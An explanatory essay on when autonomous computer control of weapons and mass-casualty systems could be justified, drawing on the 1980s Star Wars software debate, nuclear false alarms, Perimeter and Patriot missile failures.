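# When Computer Control of Lethal and Mass-Casualty Systems Would Be Safe Enough to Justify

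## What does it mean to give a computer control of a lethal system?

A computer has autonomous control of a lethal system when it selects and carries out an action that can kill people, and no human approves that particular action. Navies have had guns that can work this way since about 1980. During the debate over missile defence in the United States in the 1980s, some computer scientists argued that nobody should trust a computer with decisions on which millions of lives depend, at least until science could do things it could not then do. Those plans have ended, but the argument continues. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that by November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva had agreed only to open a path towards an international agreement on autonomous weapons. Engineering and ethics both bear on how safe a computer's decisions would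 have to be, and how anyone could know they were that safe, before people were justified in letting it act without human approval.

Computer control is unlikely to mean the same thing for every lethal system. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship against missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so it can empty the magazine in about twenty seconds. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes that more than twenty other states have adopted the gun.

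A computer that could launch nuclear missiles when its sensors indicated an attack might use much the same logic, comparing sensor data with a stored description of a threat and firing on a match. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, Hruby and Miller (2021) are not very concerned about using AI to keep nuclear communications working, but they call automated retaliatory launch "highly risky" and advise states to avoid it. Nuclear forces are a mass-casualty system, meaning one whose wrong action, or failure to act, could kill very many people at once. A nuclear reactor's protection system is another, and automatic control is routine there.

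### The steps of a lethal decision

We can divide the use of a lethal system into five steps. First, a sensor detects an object or event. Second, a person or computer identifies it, for example as a hostile missile rather than an airliner. The third step is deciding whether to use force, and the fourth is using it. The fifth is stopping, which means ceasing fire, aborting, or recalling the weapon once the reason for using it has gone. Computers already perform many of these steps, in combinations that vary between systems.

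| | Detect | Identify | Decide | Act | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun (Phalanx, automatic mode) | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer; the crew can also hold fire |
| Loitering munition (Harpy) | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer, if the target falls silent |
| US nuclear warning and launch | Satellites and radars | Computers sort the data, officers judge it | President | Launch crews | Nobody, once a missile has left |
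| Reactor shutdown | Sensors | Computer or fixed circuits | Computer or fixed circuits | Control rods drop | Operators, who decide when to restart |

Even the last step is automatic for the Phalanx. The Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older description of the gun, lists "cease fire" among its automatic functions. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, goes through a similar sequence on land. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, describes each stage. Users can launch the Harpy without knowing where any target is. It listens for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

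Only the first stage of nuclear warning is automatic. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket plumes, radars then track the missiles, and computers use the data to estimate what is coming and where it will land. Officers then judge whether the attack is real, and in the United States only the president can order a launch. A reactor's protection system, by contrast, can act without human approval. In a typical pressurised-water plant, when enough separate channels measure a pressure, temperature or neutron level beyond its limit, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core.

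Where the "decide" column lists "computer", people have still done a good deal of the work. Before anyone launched a Harpy, people had judged that active hostile radars were lawful targets, assembled the library of signals, and set how close a match had to be. The machine judged only whether a particular object, at that place and time, belonged to the category. That is a smaller task than "the machine decides" suggests, but it is the part that can go wrong in the field. As the Lieber Institute article points out, knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military targets does not tell anyone whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

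### Approval, veto, or neither

Human involvement in the final steps comes in three degrees. Under human approval, the weapon attacks a target only after a person has chosen it. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023) calls such weapons "semi-autonomous". Even then, a computer may find the targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as an operator selects the individual target or a specific group, which could be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not every tank of a particular model.

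Under human supervision with a veto, the computer selects targets and fires unless an operator intervenes. The US definition requires that the operator be able to end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. How useful the veto is depends on how much time the operator has. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in a little over three seconds, and an operator with ten seconds to question the computer's decision can do little more than trust it.

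With no human involvement, nobody can intervene after activation. An example is a munition that searches an area while out of contact with its users.

People in the field often speak of a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". The first phrase is common in public debate, but the 2012 version of the Pentagon's policy didn't contain it and didn't ban autonomous weapons, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The same weapon can also fit more than one of these categories. The newer version of the Phalanx can engage missiles automatically, but its mode for small boats keeps a person in the loop. This makes sense because a fishing boat is much easier to mistake for an attacking boat than for a cruise missile.

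Human approval is not necessarily a strong safeguard either. Hruby and Miller describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. If an officer approves whatever the computer recommends, the computer is in effect making the decision.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most discussions start from Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ..." without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, because the operator doesn't have to approve each target. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the newer text says "operator" where the 2012 version said "human operator", but the change seems to matter little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons. Excluding mines is odd in principle,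 because they are among the oldest devices that kill without anyone approving the particular victim.

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words as the Pentagon, as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the December 2025 draft from the United Nations' expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, adds identification to the definition. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand.

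The group dropped the extra verb, "identify", in May 2025 and restored it that December, and it was still there in June 2026. The worry is that a government could keep a weapon out of the category by giving a person a nominal part in identification. Sari would treat identification as part of selection and focus on the more useful question of which tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the machine. That seems right. In practice, people and machines share each of these functions, which explains why the dispute over verbs has been so hard to settle. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the American definitions because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

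None of these definitions covers a reactor's protection system, which is not a weapon. The wider term "autonomous control" includes potentially lethal actions by any system.

### Two ways to be wrong

A system of this kind can fail in two ways. False activation means that it acts when it should not, for example by firing at a friendly aircraft or launching on a false alarm. Failure to act means that it does not act when it should, for example by letting a missile hit the ship it is defending. Directive 3000.09 mostly addresses false activation, which it calls "unintended engagement". But the Department of Defense adds that minimising failure does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

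Reducing one error usually increases the other, for a reason that a little arithmetic makes plain. Suppose that a computer gives every radar contact a score *s* for how much it resembles a missile, and fires when the score exceeds a threshold *t*. Then:

- probability of false activation = P(*s* > *t*, given a harmless contact)
- probability of failure to act = P(*s* ≤ *t*, given a real missile)

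Raising the threshold *t* makes the computer less likely to fire at a harmless contact and more likely to ignore a missile. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that harmless contacts average 0 and missiles average 3. With the threshold at 1.5, the computer fires at 6.7% of harmless contacts and ignores 6.7% of missiles. With the threshold at 3, it fires at only 0.13% of harmless contacts but ignores half the missiles.

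Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. If a new radar raised the missiles' average score to 6, a threshold of 3 would hold each error to 0.13%. Combining sensors can also help. For example, three sensors might each raise a false alarm 1% of the time and miss a real threat 10% of the time. If they err independently and the system acts when at least two detect a threat, false activations fall to about 0.03% and failures to act to about 2.8%. This gain depends on the sensors' independence, and it disappears when a single cause makes all three sensors err together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

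The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, acting is worthwhile only when *p*/(1 − *p*) exceeds the harm from a false activation divided by the harm from a failure to act. For a reactor shutdown that ratio is tiny, because a needless shutdown mostly means lost electricity, while failing to shut down when necessary can melt the core. Designers therefore let the system shut the plant down on modest evidence. For a nuclear launch the ratio is enormous if the state could still retaliate later, for instance from submarines, so a launch would require near certainty that the threat is real.

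### Reliable, safe, secure, correct

People arguing about these systems often use "reliability" and "safety" interchangeably, but the words mean different things. Reliability is the probability that a system does its job when called on. A gun that fires on 999 of 1,000 commands is reliable, even if it is aimed at the wrong target. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. A gun with a jammed breech is unreliable but safe for passing aircraft, though less safe for the crew it was supposed to protect.

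Security is a system's ability to withstand deliberate interference. Hruby and Miller describe attacks on machine-learning programs, which derive their rules from data. The attacker alters an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the program puts it in the wrong category. The same program might perform very well when nobody is trying to fool it.

A program is correct if it meets its specification, the exact statement of what the system must and must not do. For example, two armies might have bought the same model of air-defence radar. One launches a munition programmed to attack any radar of that model inside a certain area, but an allied battery has moved into the area overnight and switched its radar on. The munition detects the signal, matches it to the model, and kills the allied crew. The program did what its authors intended, and testing it against the specification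 would not have revealed a fault, because the fault was in the specification.

### What makes a case easy or hard

Four features do most of the work in separating the ship's gun from the nuclear launch computer.

One factor is the number of lives at stake, counting both kinds of error. The Phalanx has a short range and a small magazine, so its worst mistake might destroy an aircraft or hit a neighbouring ship. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions, even without retaliation.

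It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile or a bullet, although a gun can at least stop firing after the first burst. A mass-casualty system can still be a fairly easy case if its action is reversible. A reactor's protection system guards against a catastrophe, and its false activation is a nuisance because operators can restart the reactor.

The strongest reason to delegate is a lack of time. When a missile is seconds away, requiring a person to approve every shot may mean leaving a ship undefended. The Department of Defense normally requires a senior review of autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised ones that protect crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and less if launched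 from a submarine close to the coast. That leaves little time to decide, but part of the pressure comes from choosing a policy of launch on warning, under which a state fires on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed. A state whose forces can survive a first strike can wait.

The remaining feature is how well the designers know the operating conditions, meaning the range of places, inputs and circumstances for which they built and tested the system. Guns like the Phalanx have worked mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places where, as Sari observes, civilians are mostly absent. A munition that hunts vehicles near a town encounters far more varied conditions. Hruby and Miller use the term "brittle failure" for what happens outside the known range, when a program built from written rules encounters a condition that no rule covers, or a machine-learning program encounters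 a situation absent from its training. The operating conditions for nuclear warning are poorly known. Early-warning systems have failed so rarely that there is little real data about their failures, and designers would have to simulate much of what they needed.

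## Why did computer scientists in the 1980s say this could not be trusted?

In 1985 American computer scientists argued in public about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a missile defence whose operating conditions nobody could know in advance. The programme, nicknamed Star Wars, began after President Ronald Reagan asked scientists in 1983 for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Its planners imagined layers of sensors and weapons, in orbit and on the ground, that would destroy Soviet missiles and warheads in flight. Computers would have to detect the launches, calculate the trajectories, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked. People might decide whether to switch the defence on, but computers would have to run the battle because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes.

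The best-known objection came from David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned in June 1985 from the panel that advised SDI's managers on computing. He had worked on programs for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no general objection to defence work. He argued in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), that nobody would ever have good grounds for trusting the software.

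### Many states and no second chance

Parnas began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Continuous functions describe most mechanical and electrical devices, so a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. If a beam holds at ten tonnes and at eleven, an engineer can be fairly confident that it will hold at ten and a half. Tests of a program don't give the same assurance, because a small change in its input can produce a large change in its output. If a program stores the number of targets in eight bits, which can hold values from 0 to 255, it may track 255 missiles perfectly and lose them all when one more appears.

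Engineers can test a device without relying on continuity if it has few enough states to try them all. A program that stores ten 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. Checking a billion states every second since the universe began would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Computer chips also have a great many states, but engineers build them largely from copies of small circuits and can test each kind completely. Programs seldom have that repetitive structure.

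In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, the computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) described a failure that the designers of the space shuttle did not anticipate. For safety, the shuttle carried four main computers running the same software. A programmer's correction to an earlier timing fault left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start out of step. They did so before the first launch, delaying it at the last minute.

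All large programs have these weaknesses, and many are useful anyway. Parnas explained this by calling programming "a trial and error craft". Companies release a program when they are finding new errors slowly enough, without knowing it is correct, and its users find many of the remaining errors. SDI's programmers could not have worked this way.

One reason was that the Soviet Union could have changed its missiles and decoys, some of them on the day of the battle. Assumptions about the target determine how fire-control software recognises a missile, how often it samples its sensors and how it filters out noise, so the Americans would have had to write a specification without knowing what it should cover. An attack could also have destroyed or jammed part of the network. Parnas had seen programs cope well with broken components only where the failures were rare, independent and predictable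 from experience, where the system had spare capacity, and where a missed deadline did no lasting harm, and SDI met none of these conditions.

No one could have tested the whole system realistically without a nuclear war. Parnas wrote that even minor changes to a military aircraft's software require ground tests and then flights that closely simulate battle, and that some faults still appear only in combat. Armed forces usually repair such faults in the field. The US Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A nuclear battle would have been over before anyone could repair the program.

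The software might have worked, but on this argument Americans would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". Parnas added a strategic consequence at a Stanford University debate that December, according to an attendee's account in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985). The United States would act as if an untrusted defence did not exist and keep relying on its own nuclear missiles, while Soviet leaders would have to plan as if the defence worked.

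### Why Parnas expected no rescue from better tools

Parnas did not expect twenty more years of research to change this. In 1977 the Navy had asked him to demonstrate the best software methods by building a second version of one of its real-time programs. The job was supposed to take two to four years and was still going on in 1985. The methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them. They also depended on experience with similar systems, and no system similar to SDI existed.

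Parnas thought "artificial intelligence" meant either a set of hard problems or one particular technique. Researchers who did well on the hard problems used ordinary scientific methods, mostly specific to each problem, so SDI could borrow little from them. The technique was rule-based programming, in which researchers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and add another rule whenever the program meets a case it cannot handle. Parnas considered this dangerous because the experts' rules were inconsistent and incomplete, and "one never knows when the program will fail". He also doubted that there were any experts to ask, since it was not clear that anybody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Modern machine learning escapes part of this criticism because it uses examples rather than an expert's rules, but nobody has examples of a decoy that the enemy has kept secret.

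In automatic programming, a person would write the specification and a computer would write the program. Parnas had heard this promised throughout his career, and he called the term "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers already had. It had once meant a machine that punched the right holes in a paper tape. Even if computers could write programs from specifications, people would still make mistakes in the specifications, and SDI's designers lacked the information to write one that anyone could trust.

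Every formal proof of correctness that David Parnas had seen was for a program of well under 500 lines with a neat mathematical task, whereas planners of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) expected six to ten million lines. He also knew of no way to prove that a program would still work after an enemy had damaged unknown parts of its hardware. Computer-checked proofs now cover much larger programs. His objection about specifications is harder to overcome, because a proof shows that a program meets its specification, and "the specification itself might be wrong or incomplete".

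### Stating the right intention

Borning applied this last objection to nuclear warning and command systems, which, unlike SDI, already existed. He defined reliability more broadly than engineers usually do, to include whether a system does what its designers intended, and even what they should have intended, had they only known.

The Gemini V spacecraft landed 100 miles from its intended landing point because a programmer had ignored the earth's motion around the sun. Nothing had broken, and the computer carried out its instructions. Similarly, an American warning system reported the rising moon as a Soviet attack in 1960 because nobody had thought of the moon when specifying the system's behaviour. A proof that the system met this faulty specification would have succeeded without revealing the omission. Borning suggested replacing the term "proof of correctness" with "proof of relative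 consistency" because such a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree.

Designers cannot fix this by making a longer list of circumstances, because what they leave out is what they have not thought of. Simulation is limited for the same reason, because people simulate the events they anticipate. The usual remedy is a long period of real use. Routine operation will soon expose an omission like the moon, but the conditions that matter most for nuclear command are those in which both sides are on high alert, and creating them repeatedly for testing would be far too dangerous.

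Borning argued that there was considerable doubt about whether these systems could be reliable enough, and that they had to meet a higher standard than any other computer system because a failure could help to start a nuclear war. He did not try to prove that they would fail, and his argument puts the burden of proof on those who would rely on the computer. That seems right where a state has a safer alternative, such as waiting, but less obviously right for a ship's defensive gun, because leaving the automatic mode off can also be dangerous.

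Borning thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, mainly because officers had enough time to notice that a computer was wrong. He worried more about a crisis in which several errors happened at once and officers were more likely to believe a warning.

### The launch-on-warning debate

Launch on warning would take away much of that time. Interest in the policy grew as missiles became accurate enough to threaten other missiles in their silos. Half the warheads from an American Minuteman III were expected to land within 280 metres of the target, compared with 1,300 metres for the older Titan II, and Soviet missiles had improved similarly. If a state launched on warning, its missiles would have left their silos before the attacker's warheads arrived.

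In May 1983 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and General John Vessey told senators that the new MX missile would be vulnerable in existing silos "only if we ride out the attack". They refused to say whether the policy was changing. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command defended launch on warning as an option that was useful even if nobody ever exercised it, because an enemy could not rule it out. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning", whatever the declared policy was.

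The physicist and defence consultant Richard Garwin proposed a limited version, for use only if American submarines became vulnerable. Once infrared satellites had detected a massive attack, about fifty Minuteman missiles would take off. The response would be entirely predetermined, and the national leadership would judge only whether a massive attack was under way. The missiles could fly unarmed until they received a coded command to arm. Garwin argued that this added no more risk of accidental launch than the existing system carried, and supported the argument with a calculation:

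- expected accidental launches per year = (stray signals per year) × (chance that a stray signal matches the launch code)

Garwin expected less than one stray signal a year but allowed for 1,000 a minute, or about 526 million a year. If the code has twenty digits, each signal has one chance in 10²⁰ of matching it, so at that rate an accidental launch would happen about once in 190 billion years. Garwin estimated that this risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

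Borning accepted the arithmetic "in a narrow sense" but called it "most misleading", because it leaves out false launches caused by sensor faults, software faults, human error and events that nobody foresaw. If the sensors and the people reading them wrongly reported a massive attack once in a thousand years, that would be about 190 million times as often as the accident that Garwin calculated, so a longer launch code would make practically no difference to the total rate of false launches.

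Garwin's plan might even have raised the other rates. Existing practice was to seek confirmation from both satellites and radar, while the plan relied on several satellites of one kind, which could all fail from the same cause. Garwin's safeguard against a false warning was that the missiles would be unarmed. But Borning pointed out that the Soviet Union would see fifty missiles approaching and might retaliate. The condition about submarines also matters a great deal, because a state that can safely wait has little reason to accept any of these risks.

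The dispute reached a federal court in San Francisco as *Johnson v. Secretary of Defense*. The plaintiff alleged that the defence secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability, and that this unlawfully usurped Congress's power to declare war and delegated the president's powers to subordinates, since the president would have no time to decide. The objection about subordinates applies even if no computer gives the order, because a president who has too little time to decide has already delegated the decision.

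### The replies

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought the critics were presenting a political opinion as a scientific result. In July 1985 drafts of *Computing for SDI*, he wrote that "no law of computer science" rules out verifying even the most complex programs (McCarthy, 1985). He argued that researchers could develop any better verification methods SDI needed while engineers built the hardware, and that the defence could deter an attack without being perfect.

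McCarthy's main example was the telephone network. In a letter drafted on 31 July, McCarthy (1985) stated that AT&T's electronic switching program had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections between nodes, compared with an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI. He also stated that the program had worked from the start. Engineers also write programs for emergencies that are too dangerous to stage. They can prove parts of these programs correct and simulate battles "more stressing than a real attack".

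He was right that no theorem forbids a correct program of ten million lines, and the example is a good answer to the claim that size alone makes software untrustworthy. But Parnas said his argument did not depend on size. Callers could also tolerate the telephone network's failures. A contributor to the Arms-Discussion Digest recalled hearing from a Bell engineer that the system might drop 25,000 calls at once, and that each caller would curse and dial again. A simulated battle can also be harsher than a real one in every way its designers thought of and still omit the trick the enemy uses.

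In December, McCarthy (1985) proposed in *Statement on SDI* that someone survey earlier large systems to find out what share of their failures, delays and cost overruns had come from software. His impression from reading newspapers was that hardware had caused nearly all of them, which would leave room to spend more on software if SDI needed it. He noted that nobody on either side had done the survey. It would have been worth doing, although it would have described systems that people had been able to test and repair.

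The panel from which Parnas had resigned gave the most substantial reply. In the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), its remaining members agreed with much of the criticism, accepting that the software would contain errors and that nobody could test the full system short of a war. They did not expect artificial intelligence, automatic programming or proof to be enough on their own. But they blamed the system's design rather than the state of software, because SDI's contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and left the software to coordinate them all, as if the defence were "a single organism".

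The panel preferred a loose hierarchy of battle groups, each able to fight by itself. Stations in orbit would choose their own targets, so two of them would sometimes shoot at the same missile. A preliminary analysis and simulations suggested that this duplication would require only about 20% more shots than perfect coordination during the missiles' powered ascent. Engineers could test each station or group separately and infer how the whole system would perform, as they already did for offensive missiles. Different companies could supply different stations, so that one programmer's mistake would not disable them all. People would keep control over weapon release and could arm only some of the groups.

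This is a serious argument because it changes the problem instead of relying on better tools. It holds only to the extent that the stations fail independently. If each of 400 stations works with probability 0.8, independently of the others, about 320 will work, and usually between 304 and 336. If all 400 share a fault that appears only in battle, perhaps none will work.

Borning doubted that the stations would be independent. They would have to exchange data to track warheads and recognise decoys, and debris and radiation from one station's successful interception could blind another's sensors. At Stanford, Parnas made a similar point about the layers of the defence. Suppose each of three layers lets through a tenth of the warheads that reach it. If the layers are independent, about 9 of the Soviet Union's 9,000 warheads will get through, but if the same warheads escape every layer, 900 will.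 The panel admitted that some coordination in the middle of the warheads' flight was too valuable to give up, and that engineers would have to rely on simulation to test it.

Two of the panel's members, Charles Seitz and its chairman, Danny Cohen, defended the design against Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, another computer scientist, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1985. Kevin Bowyer's *"Star Wars" Revisited* (2002) reconstructs the arguments for use in teaching. Seitz argued that hierarchies are well understood, match the way information would flow through the defence, and divide the software into parts that engineers can build and test. He considered the architecture much more important than the programming technique. Bowyer's *Video Review* records that Cohen thought designers might even turn the software's size into an asset. Cohen also pointed to the space shuttle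 as an example of large, complex software that worked. Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch until the last second, but the president cannot telephone Moscow to postpone a war.

Bowyer concluded that Seitz had not refuted Parnas. In his summary, which he admitted was simplified, Parnas said "We can't test it" and Seitz answered "We can build it". This is slightly unfair to Seitz, whose panel had thought a good deal about testing, but neither Seitz nor Cohen could show that the stations would stay independent when a real opponent tried to defeat them.

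The two sides also had different goals. Adams writes in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* that Parnas took Reagan's words literally and asked whether the defence could make nuclear weapons obsolete, while Cohen counted any progress towards missile defence as a major accomplishment. An unproven defence might well make an attacker less sure of success, but it could not justify giving up the missiles it was supposed to replace.

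By 2002 the United States was planning against a handful of warheads rather than thousands, and Bowyer thought designers might now gain some confidence by building in far more capacity than they expected to need. But they still could not know what an enemy would do. When an engineer accused the contractor TRW of exaggerating how well its software could tell warheads from decoys, a review team found the programs "well designed", provided the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use.

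### Which premises depended on the tools of 1985

Some of the critics' premises described the state of programming when they wrote. Others would hold for any computer.

| Premise | Did it depend on the tools of 1985? |
|---|---|
| Provers can handle only a few hundred lines | Yes |
| Artificial intelligence offers only hand-written rules or methods specific to one problem | Yes |
| Automatic programming is just a higher-level language | Yes |
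| A program has too many states to test one by one | No, though a proof can cover many states at once |
| The battle is too short for repairs | Partly: a computer might repair itself in time, but the repair could add a new fault |
| The enemy can act outside the specification | No |
| A full realistic test would be a war | No |
| A specification may not state what people really want | No |

Repairing the software during a battle could introduce new errors. Borning quoted an estimate that 20 to 50% of corrections to a program do so, and nobody could test the correction first.

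Each side's argument implies a list of advances. To answer Parnas and Borning, researchers would need:

- a way to check a specification against what people want, including in circumstances that nobody listed, or a system that recognises such circumstances and responds safely;
- evidence of how the system performs against an opponent who is free to invent new tricks;
- a sound way to infer its behaviour in a crisis from peacetime tests and simulations;
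- proofs that cover the whole system, including many programs running at once on damaged hardware;
- repairs that are fast enough for the battle and do not add faults of their own.

McCarthy, Seitz and Cohen were more hopeful, but their case also depended on work that nobody had finished:

- methods of proof and simulation that keep pace with the weapons;
- evidence that separate stations fail independently, and that programmers at different companies do not make the same mistakes;
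- a demonstration that the remaining communication between stations cannot spread a failure;
- an agreed standard for how good an imperfect defence has to be.

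## What has happened when computers took part in such decisions?

By the time Parnas resigned in 1985, American warning computers had reported several Soviet attacks that were not happening, and officers had dismissed each report. These incidents suggest that an unreliable computer can be tolerable if a competent person checks it, but later cases make that harder to accept. People have approved attacks on the wrong targets, sometimes when the computer's data were right. Meanwhile, a system in fighter aircraft has saved pilots because it does not wait for anyone's approval.

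### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 5 October 1960, the rising moon set off a false alarm at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. According to Borning, NORAD's computers reported a 99.9% certainty of attack. That figure could reflect only the possibilities that the designers had considered. By the usual account, a senior officer asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting. A Soviet attack seemed unlikely while he was there, but the computers had no way to take that into account.

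The false alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing because the data came from a simulated attack. Ten fighters took off, and the senior duty officers held a conference. Accounts differ on how the data reached the live warning system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes this to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection of declassified documents, attributes it to routine testing on an overloaded computer. In both accounts, the computer correctly processed false input. Officers checked with the radar stations, which had detected no missiles. It also helped that relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm.

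A single faulty chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending filler messages, which had the same form as attack messages but gave the number of missiles as zero. When the chip failed, it put random digits in place of the zeros. The designers had included none of the standard methods for detecting such errors. Early on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles from submarines, then more, then none, and then missiles from Soviet territory. About 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. Officers doubted the attack because NORAD's own screens showed no missiles, the command posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers made no sense.

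NORAD left the equipment unchanged to see whether the fault would return, and it returned three days later. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that some bomber crews started their engines again, but this time the officers did not hold a threat conference. Random digits are much easier to recognise as an error than a simulated attack, which is designed to look real.

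Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that more false alerts were likely but that "human safeguards" would contain them, according to the National Security Archive. Borning largely agreed about the incidents. But an official of the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements may be compatible, since Borning was discussing a missile launch and the official may have been thinking of bombers and alert levels. The chip cost 46 cents, while correcting the fault, along with the test procedures and facilities, cost more than $16 million.

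The Soviet Union had a similar alarm on 26 September 1983, three weeks after one of its fighters shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported that it was false, reasoning that the United States would not start a war with five missiles and that the new system was not yet trustworthy. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, but it could not have done so that early. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

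It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though he is often credited with it. He could not order a launch, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. He later put the odds that the warning was real at about even. He also assumed that an American attack would open with a large strike, and an officer who expected a small one might have reported an attack.

### How automatic was Perimeter?

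In the same period the Soviet Union was building Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. It entered service in 1985. In the best-documented account, Perimeter is less automatic than the machine Western writers often describe, a "Dead Hand" that would launch the missiles by itself. That account, David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications.

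In this account, the leadership first had to activate the system during a crisis. Sensors then looked for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether its links to the military command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, it gave a few officers in a deep bunker the authority to launch. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the remaining missiles. Nobody knows whether officers who had trained for this one task would have refused to perform it.

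Hoffman reports that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. Former officials whom John Hines and colleagues interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995) gave conflicting accounts, so some doubt remains. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but how it works today is secret.

Yarynich defended Perimeter with a serious argument that it made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, knowing that the country could still retaliate if the warning turned out to be true. The argument depends on the sensors working and on leaders choosing to wait, and no known crisis has tested either.

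### Missiles, guns and an airliner

Smaller weapons have a longer record because armed forces have used them in battle. The worst known failure to fire came on 25 February 1991, when an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, the missile killed 28 people and wounded 97, and the Patriot air-defence battery protecting the area never fired.

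The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary arithmetic cannot represent 0.1 exactly, and the computer's 24-bit version was too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

- clock error = 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) calculated that this shifted the radar's search area for the Scud by 687 metres. The computer found nothing there, so it gave the crew no target to approve.

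Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had shown that the Patriot lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. The Army modified the software, but the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army had also told its batteries that "very long" running times could cause trouble, but it did not say how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock. Nobody had expected the Patriot to run for so long, and its designers had not originally built it to stop Scuds.

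During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot made the opposite error. On 23 March a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment did not reply to the battery's signal, and the crew, believing they were under attack, fired and killed both airmen. Britain's inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the crew's training had not prepared them to spot false alarms. It also found that the computer would probably have changed its classification if the crew had waited. Ten days later Patriots shot down an American F/A-18, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot.

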